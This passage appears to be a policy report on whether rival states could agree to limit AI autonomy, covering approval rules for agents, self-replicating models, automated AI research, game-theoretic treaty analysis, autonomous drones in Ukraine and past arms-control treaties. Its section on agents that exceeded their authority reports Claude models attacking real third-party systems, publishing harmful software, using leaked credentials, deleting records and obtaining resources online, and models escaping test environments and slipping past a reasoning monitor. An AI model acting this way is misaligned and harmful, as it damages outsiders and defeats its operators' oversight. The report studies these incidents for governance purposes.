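Models can also reproduce in ways other than copying their files. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several, including a model that trains a "child" on its own output and one that copies its weights with small random changes. Small models can evolve in these ways. Training a child is still too difficult and expensive for a large model, though leading models can write the code for small replicators. A rule against exact copies would not cover these other methods.

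Most requirements of a duty on people are good security. A company that keeps its weights where its agents cannot reach them also protects them from thieves. The exception is a developer that publishes its weights. In some of Palisade's trials, agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from their own machine. A duty to keep weights out of an agent's reach would effectively ban open publication, and Beijing might see that as aimed at companies such as Alibaba. A duty covering only the orders people give and the networks they connect would be easier to accept, but it would leave the weights within reach of anyone careless or malicious.

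### A rule for unsupervised agents

A rule on unsupervised agents needs to specify which actions require approval, what access an agent may have and who may approve. In an Anthropic example described by The Rundown AI, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. A rule for a power company could similarly let an agent read logs and test repairs freely, but require a control-room engineer to approve any change to equipment that serves customers. The agent would get a password for that equipment only after the engineer approved the change, and the password would expire an hour later.

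Premise 1 holds for such a rule, but the list of actions is hard to write. If the list is too short, the agent may do serious damage with a series of steps that each seem harmless. If it is too long, the engineer will approve requests without reading them.

Existing laws provide only part of a model. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying too heavily on their output, disregard that output and stop the systems. In most cases, a person must be able to intervene but doesn't have to approve each action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

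The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk, and the Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

China's closest equivalents also do not require approval for an agent's actions. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse a decision that a company makes by automated means alone if it has a major effect on their interests. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their public services produce. The measures do not apply to systems that a company develops and uses but does not offer to the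 public in China. The EU Act similarly exempts much research and development before a product reaches the market. Both sets of rules therefore leave room for unsupervised agents inside an AI company.

### The case for stopping short of full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, of the AI company Hugging Face, want a stricter rule. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. On their scale, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code without preset limits. They prefer partially autonomous agents, over which a person keeps some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

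That example supports leaving a single enormous decision to trained staff who can consult independent evidence. It is weaker evidence for relying on an office worker who has to approve 300 small steps in a day. For such steps, a separate automated check may be safer than a person, as it was in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

Mitchell and colleagues' definition also combines an ability, writing and running new code, with permission to do so without preset limits. Today's coding agents all have the ability, so only the preset limits keep them from being fully autonomous under this definition. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would have to either restrict the ability to write and run code, which would mean giving up a great deal, or regulate how people set up the agents they already have.

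The commercial case against such a ban is strong and growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studies the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

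People employed or paid by OpenAI wrote the Codex study, and heavy use does not prove that the work was worth doing. An agent given a long task may still be supervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. For now, people often have to step in anyway, so a rule requiring them to do so at important moments would be less of a burden than the demand for delegation suggests. That burden will grow as agents need less help.

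Premise 2 therefore fails if the rule requires approval of every step, but it may hold if the rule covers only a few serious actions, such as deleting records, changing who has access to a system or running software on someone else's computers.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Even a well-drafted rule works only if the agent's actual access matches what its operators meant to allow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases where the two did not match. An outside partner had built exercises in which Claude models had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

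| Model | How it treated its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described them as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real | Published harmful software in a public repository, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Tested the connection and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet | Broke into outsiders' accounts, and stopped when it recognised that they were real |
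| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The operators meant to authorise an attack on one machine in a closed exercise, but their instructions did not list which systems Claude could attack. The access they gave it extended to the whole internet. A treaty inspector who read only the instructions would have concluded that the exercise was isolated and posed no danger to anyone outside it.

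Clearer instructions would have helped with Opus 4.7. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 continued even when Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, the company regretted relying so much on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

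In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate in a real setting may be lower than 30%.

Automated monitoring had mixed results. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied closely. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. An overseer who relies on an agent's own account of its actions could make the same mistake.

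These conditions were unusual because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It also found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Better configuration would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent every case. In August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately connected it (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An agent can therefore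 exceed its authority when someone mistakenly gives it too much access, when it misuses access it was meant to have, or when it takes access nobody gave it.

Mythos 5's behaviour is also relevant to self-replication. To register an account, it tried to find money for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider that the repository had not blocked. Obtaining resources is one of the abilities RepliBench measures, and AISI had seen progress only in simplified settings. Mythos 5 did not copy itself, but it obtained some of what it needed on the real internet.

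A state that signed an autonomy limit could break it without anyone deciding to. If an agent run by one of its companies entered a rival's hospital network, the rival might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A rule that only forbids operators from authorising such intrusions would not cover an agent that acted without authorisation. States would also need to make operators responsible for what their agents can reach and require them to report escapes promptly.

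### Automated AI research

AI companies use agents to develop the next generation of AI. An approval step in this research can slow the improvement of AI, while in most other work it slows only a particular product or operation.

OpenAI published its latest figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The Rundown AI reports the main results:

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
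|---|---|---|
| Success on delegated tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on delegated tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents finished these tasks without anyone stepping in. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Performance also varies greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

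AI research still depends heavily on people. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and credited humans with the ideas they discussed that led to GPT-6 Astra. They said Codex had helped produce important insights about the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad request, under human supervision.

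METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that performance on clearly defined tasks was improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

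If the estimate is about right, a country that stopped using AI in AI research would progress much more slowly and fall steadily behind a rival that kept using it. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for at least half of that increase, giving it up would reduce the rate to 1.45 or less, a loss of about 24% or more. If AI accounts for all of it, the loss would be about 47%.

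An approval rule would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI, but how much smaller depends on how often agents have to ask. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (nearly 46 hours) per researcher per day. If agents had to ask for approval after every ten minutes of work, each researcher would receive about 274 requests a day and, at a minute each, spend more than four and a half hours on them. If agents asked every two hours, each researcher would receive 23 requests and spend less than half an hour on them. But a person who checks only every two hours may not notice a bad experiment, or an agent outside its permitted area, until it is too late.

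In August 2026, OpenAI required more secure research environments for its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the decline by moving it to other models. This suggests that restricting one dangerous model need not leave much hardware idle, though research may still have slowed because experiments on a weaker model may be less useful. It also shows how easily a narrow rule can shift activity to models it does not cover.

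A treaty could require a named person to approve every large training run with barely any effect on companies. OpenAI states that people still choose its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But agents could do nearly all the work between approvals, so this rule would not slow the process that worries people. The Beijing scientists put copying and self-improvement in the same red line, and they require human "assistance" as well as approval. Requiring assistance would slow development much more, because people would have to take part in the work itself and would become the bottleneck.

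How urgent this is depends on how soon people stop being necessary. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings to mean that, by simple extrapolation, full self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, is less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

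Requiring approval for what agents do in AI research slows that research. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would support the rule for that reason, but a government that accepts autonomy limits because they leave it free to compete would see the slowdown as a reason to refuse. Premise 2 fails here even if the rule never mentions capability, because limiting what agents may do in AI research today also limits how capable the next models will be.

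## Why a rival would accept or refuse

Two rivals have a reason to sign an agreement on autonomy if each does better when both hold back than when neither holds back (premise 3). Whether they keep it also depends on how much one could gain by breaking it while the other complies.

### Two versions of the choice

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to require human approval for some kind of action. The table shows one rival's score for each of the four outcomes in two standard games. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

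| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the agreement alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Neither holds back | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Premise 3 is true in both games, because each state gets 3 points if both keep human approval and only 1 if both drop it. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains a point by dropping approval whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps approval, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. If both states reason this way, both drop approval and each gets 1.

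In a stag hunt, hunters need each other to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. Similarly, a state here wants to hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability q, the average payoff is 3q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, for dropping approval, so holding back is better when q is above one half. Reassurance can therefore be enough in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a state also needs a way to punish cheating.

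Researchers disagree about which game describes competition in AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as a stag hunt. They reason that a state that was winning could provoke a war or lose control of the system it built, so it should prefer mutual restraint even to a race it might win. Both analyses concern capability, but the same disagreement applies to autonomy. Which model fits depends on how heavily governments weigh the immediate danger of falling behind against a possible later disaster.

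### How long cheating can go undetected

States can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to face it repeatedly. Suppose each state complies until it catches the other cheating, then drops the agreement for good. The discount factor d is how much a state values a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today, and k is the number of periods before the rival detects the cheating and responds.

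A state that always complies gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3 / (1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth (4 − 3dᵏ) / (1 − d). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating on a rival that complies, and the denominator is what it loses once the rival stops complying. With d = 0.9, a state would comply if cheating took ten periods to detect (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35) but not if it took eleven (about 0.31). A state that cares less about the future, with d = 0.7, would cheat if it could go undetected for more than three periods. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) also finds that cooperation becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, when news of cheating takes longer to spread through a network.

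A state also has to be fairly sure that its rival has cheated before it retaliates. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who punish only after enough statistical evidence of cheating has built up. A government that waits for stronger evidence is less likely to abandon an agreement over a false alarm, but it gives a rival that is cheating more time to continue.

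The calculation assumes that a state that cheats can still be punished later. If it could win a war within k periods, later retaliation would not deter it. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), near-real-time checks on AI agreements would leave a state that cheats perhaps only hours to do something decisive. Both sides could abandon an autonomy limit quickly. An army could let thousands of drones choose their own targets by changing a setting, but its rival could do the same if it had built similar drones. A state would therefore gain most from cheating in a surprise attack.

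Even if cheating would be detected quickly, rivals may never start cooperating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development and finds that two states can sustain it if neither loses more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from cooperating. But racing is also an equilibrium, since neither state gains by stopping alone. If the payoffs make an agreement possible, somebody still has to propose one that the other side believes.

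### Replication, office work and research

For most states, a ban on self-replication is closest to a stag hunt. A government that released a self-copying model against a rival could not be sure of keeping the copies off its own hospitals' networks, so breaking the ban alone is worth less to it than a ban both sides keep. For an intelligence service that believed it could contain the copies, the ban would be a prisoner's dilemma.

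Office agents fit neither game. If American companies let agents process invoices without approval, China loses little, and Chinese companies can save money the same way. Both countries are better off when neither holds back, so premise 3 fails and they have nothing to trade. Either may want domestic rules to protect its own customers, but it can adopt them without a promise from the other. An agreement could still cover agents that enter another country's networks, because those agents do harm the rival.

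A government that mainly fears falling behind would see automated AI research as a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that gave up AI assistance while its rivals kept it could lose a quarter to a half of its rate of progress. If the government instead accepts Katzke and Futerman's argument and expects even the winner to lose control, it would see a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

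For autonomous targeting, there is combat evidence from Ukraine.

### Why armies want weapons that act alone

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine are both developing AI drones in the hope of getting around jamming and relying less on human operators. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) calls alternatives such as AI guidance "vital" when a drone loses its link to the pilot. With Ukraine's TFL-1 system, a person chooses the target and the drone can finish the attack alone if the link fails. Euromaidan Press (2026), citing the defence ministry, reports that some of Ukraine's long-range drones also switch to autonomous control for the final approach and can find their way without satellite navigation by comparing the ground with stored images.

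Estimates of how much autonomous navigation improves drones' success rate vary. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the rate at 10–20% without it and 70–80% with it. Kirichenko (2025) gives an increase from 30–50% to around 80%. Taking the middle of each range, an army without autonomous navigation would need five times as many drones per hit by CSIS's figures, but only twice as many by Kirichenko's. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in high numbers. But even a doubling of the success rate matters to an army short of drones and pilots.

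Pilots are scarce partly because Russia targets them. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, and front-line units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they should have. Drones with autonomous features help because soldiers can learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day, CSIS found.

The shortage of soldiers is a problem for premise 3. CSIS calls replacing soldiers with machines an "existential necessity" for Ukraine, because Russia has far more troops. A country in that position may do better when both sides use autonomous weapons than when neither does. If so, it would refuse a mutual limit even with perfect verification.

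The need for speed gives armies another reason to refuse limits on autonomy. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could get people killed. On offence, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets, which is the bottleneck any approval rule creates, and The Cipher Brief asks at what point their review stops being a real check. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that deciding faster than the enemy is a matter of survival.

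This evidence mostly concerns drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, which the Geneva definition appears to exclude. There is less evidence about weapons that choose their own targets:

- Ukrainian technicians examined captured Russian V2U drones and found no parts for an operator to control them, but enough computing power to run targeting software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and has kept developing its use despite civilian casualties.
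- A report in June 2026 claimed that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar and killed some of them, probably in mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

An autonomy limit that allows drones to finish attacks on targets a person has chosen could therefore leave Ukraine most of the measured benefit. Armies can also beat jamming while keeping the pilot in control throughout, as Ukraine does by guiding some drones through fibre-optic cables. But a cable restricts where a drone can fly, and a drone sent 150 kilometres to look for supply trucks may lose its link long before there is a truck for the pilot to choose.

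### Two American decisions

On 30 November 2026, ten days after Bessent described the understanding with Xi, the Pentagon set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command in an internal memo. The command will bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo schedules talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and the nomination of a commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities".

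The command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Despite the command's name, this does not commit the United States to weapons that act without approval, because a drone without a crew can still wait for an operator's decision. But the plan relies on large numbers of cheap drones, which would make it harder for people to approve each attack.

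The United States is also behind in drone production. By about June 2026, manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones ordered under one Pentagon programme, while Ukraine was on track to make five to six million that year, according to Horowitz and colleagues. A government still building a drone force has good reason to put off any limit until it knows what the force can do.

The Pentagon also rejected a condition from one of its suppliers, Anthropic, that it not use Claude to run autonomous weapons. This is limited evidence about treaties, because the condition would have bound only American forces, which is the outcome worth 0 in both games. A government could reject that and still accept a limit that also bound China. The Pentagon could also have agreed and used another company's model in its weapons, so it was probably objecting in part to a supplier having any say.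 The dispute does show that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using advanced models in autonomous weapons, even if it has no immediate plan to do so.

### Why commanders might accept a limit

Commanders have selfish reasons to keep people in charge. A weapon that picks its own targets may hit friendly troops or a decoy, or destroy a bridge the army needs the next day. Tsvok told AP that the aim is "not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield". Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, similarly describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. CSIS found that Ukraine wanted to automate nearly everything except the decision to attack.

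An army that already works this way gives up little by promising to continue, but the preference has limits. Octopus shows that Ukraine will do without individual approvals where people are too slow to give them, and the V2U suggests that Russia will tolerate a lot of error.

Fear of an accidental war gives governments a stronger reason to accept restrictions on autonomy. If one side's drones can attack without approval, the other may feel it has to automate its defences, and the two systems could react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Small Wars Journal compares this to a "flash crash", in which automated trading makes a market collapse within minutes.

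Suppose patrol drones from two navies meet 20 times a day, and once in every 10,000 meetings one of them mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for an attack and opens fire. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is about 52%. If a person reviews each decision to fire and catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance falls to about 7%. A reviewer who approves nearly everything would barely reduce the risk.

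A state that breaks the agreement alone can still start such a war by mistake, so the danger lowers its payoff for doing so. If that payoff falls from 4 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The danger deters most between armed states at peace, such as the United States and China in the western Pacific. Russia and Ukraine are already at war, so they have much less to fear from an accidental attack. Rivals with the same drone can therefore face a stag hunt in one place and a prisoner's dilemma in another, and armies that would keep a limit while on patrol may abandon it once a war starts.

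### Whether the price of restraint rises

A state loses very little by giving up a weapon that does not work. In mid-2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to an Institute for the Study of War report cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. If autonomous weapons become more useful as they become more reliable, states should find it easiest to give them up early.

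The spread of AI guidance since then supports this. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting became common on short-range drones during 2025 and on mid-range ones in 2026, and has largely solved the problem of jamming. By early September 2026, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of a single model, the Hornet, in three months. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine would lose far more by giving up AI guidance now than it would have two years ago.

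An agreement is harder to keep when a state gains more by breaking it alone. If that payoff rises from 4 to 6 and the others stay the same, dᵏ has to be at least 3/5. With d = 0.9, the agreement can then survive a delay of at most four periods, down from ten. Greater reliability also makes accidents rarer, so mutual autonomy seems less dangerous. If the payoff for mutual autonomy rises from 1 to 2 while breaking the agreement alone still pays 4, the longest delay is six periods.

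The evidence does not show the same increase for weapons that choose their own targets. The Hornet can detect and attack targets autonomously, but Rozouvan's source did not say how often a person had chosen the target first. UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (September 2026) reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator. Better guidance may even reduce the military disadvantage of having a person choose the target, because fewer of those attacks fail once a drone can finish them under jamming.

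That may change soon. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. If that happens and the weapons work, relying on humans to select targets will also become a greater military disadvantage. Governments that want to protect human target selection would do better to reach an agreement before they know whether the weapons work.

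### Leaders and followers

Both games give the two rivals the same payoffs, but a country that is ahead in AI may value a limit differently from one that is behind. In May 2026, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. He said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead, and he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also quotes his plan to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and spread them to the world.

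An autonomy limit suits a leader better than a pause does, because the leader can keep extending its lead. But the leader may also have more to give up, since its systems are likely to be the first that an army can trust to act alone. The limit protects a follower from weapons it cannot yet match. However, the leader keeps improving those weapons, so if the agreement collapses in five years, the follower will be worse off than if it had never relied on the agreement.

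Suppose breaking the agreement alone gives the leader 6 and the follower 4, with the other payoffs as before and d = 0.9. To deter cheating, the follower then has to detect the leader's within four periods, while the leader can take up to ten to detect the follower's. The follower therefore needs better inspections than the leader, which also has more advanced technology to hide from inspectors.

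A research lead also gives less protection under an autonomy limit than under a pause. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it learns much from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. The figures come from a hypothetical scenario, but they illustrate how a lead gives the leader time to notice cheating and respond under a pause. A follower that already has capable drones can break an autonomy limit by changing their software, without catching up on research.

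Chinese analysts have put more weight on avoiding accidents than on giving up weapons. Before the May summit, they told Wang that they expected the two presidents to concentrate on broader matters such as communication channels, which could stop military AI from escalating a crisis. Such a channel would suit China as the follower, since it would make accidents less dangerous and leave China free to catch up. But the analysts were predicting a summit's agenda, which is weak evidence of what Beijing would trade. Bessent also had an obvious interest in presenting the talks as a product of American strength. By September, he was describing the United States as open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*), which suggests that the United States saw something to gain as well.

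No single country leads in everything. The United States may consider itself ahead in advanced AI models but behind in producing cheap drones. It could then favour limiting the autonomy of AI agents, because it would keep its lead there, and resist a similar limit on drones until the new command has had time to build them.

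## Past agreements that restricted a feature or a use

Rival states have agreed several times to restrict one feature or use of a technology while still competing in the rest. Between 1930 and 1995 they made such agreements on submarines, nuclear tests, biological weapons, missile defences, bombers and lasers. Some of these agreements lasted for decades. But navies dropped the submarine rules soon after a war began, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban from the day it took effect.

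### Two bans that depend on purpose

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapon has other functions in combat. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not eyes behind binoculars or gunsights. States may not transfer these weapons to anyone, but the protocol does not stop them from developing or storing their own. Armies may still use laser rangefinders and "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. If a rangefinder happens to blind a soldier, the army has not broken the ban, but it must train its troops and take other feasible precautions to prevent this.

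Armies give up little under the protocol. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a dazzler also takes an enemy soldier out of the fight, and they judged in 2022 that the ban had worked "remarkably well". Nobody inspects arsenals for blinding lasers, but if an army used them often, doctors would notice many soldiers with the same unusual injury. The protocol is still a modest precedent, because hardly any army depended on these weapons when states gave them up.

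The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers far more, banning development, production and stockpiling as well as transfer, but it also depends on purpose. States may not hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

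At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ-weapons programme. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, describes a secret network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan that involved the ministries of agriculture and health as well as the army. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme ever.

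Outsiders would have had trouble recognising the weapons work even if they had seen it. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet weapons scientists had both used classical genetic selection to breed hardier and more virulent germs. Civilian microbiologists also select strains, for other purposes. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

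The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but American intelligence spread false stories that it was secretly continuing. Soviet officials seem to have believed them and increased their production of anthrax weapons in response, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas described in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Moscow had approved its expansion for other reasons too, so the stories were at most part of the cause. But the United States could not have proved that it had stopped, even if it had wanted to.

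The laser ban and the germ ban both restrict weapons by their purpose, so that alone cannot explain why the laser ban held and the germ ban did not. Armies would have to break the laser ban on a battlefield, in front of the enemy, while the Soviet Union could break the germ ban indoors.

### A rule that submarines could not follow

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Navies could still own submarines and torpedo enemy warships without warning. A protocol of 1936 restated the rule for all countries, and every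 great power had accepted it within about a year. The UK government's *Submarine Warfare 1936 Status list* also includes landlocked Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia.

The rule was clear, and breaking it was hard to hide, because survivors and missing ships would give the attacker away. But obeying it could get a submarine sunk. A submarine depends on stealth, and once it surfaces to give a warning, a merchant ship can ram it or open fire. It also has no room for another ship's crew. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Down Went McGinty* pointed out in 1932 that a submarine "isn't even a safe place for its own personnel". These problems had already appeared in the First World War. German submarines gave warnings at first, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and by 1917 German submarines were sinking ships on sight.

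Hitler nevertheless ordered his submarines to follow the rule on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even an unarmed ship could radio a submarine's position to the Royal Navy. Within weeks, Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that sailed unlit near the British Isles or used their radios when stopped. Scharre and Lamberth think it is unfair to describe these as attacks on civilian vessels, because the ships were by then helping to fight.

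Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, without waiting for Japan to do so first. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* reports that the US Navy and its lawyers knew this would violate the 1936 London Protocol and had prepared justifications, such as necessity and reprisal. Here each side's countermeasures gave the other a reason to stop complying, though reciprocity can also keep a rule in place.

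### Moving nuclear tests underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricts nuclear tests by location. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders. They left underground tests out because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The treaty has no inspectors, and each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect explosions in the three forbidden places from far away.

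The three countries moved their tests underground and kept them there, although some explosions leaked radioactive material. France and China did not join, and China tested in the air until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. The American arsenal kept growing until about 1967 and the Soviet one until the 1980s. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union each had well over 20,000 nuclear weapons.

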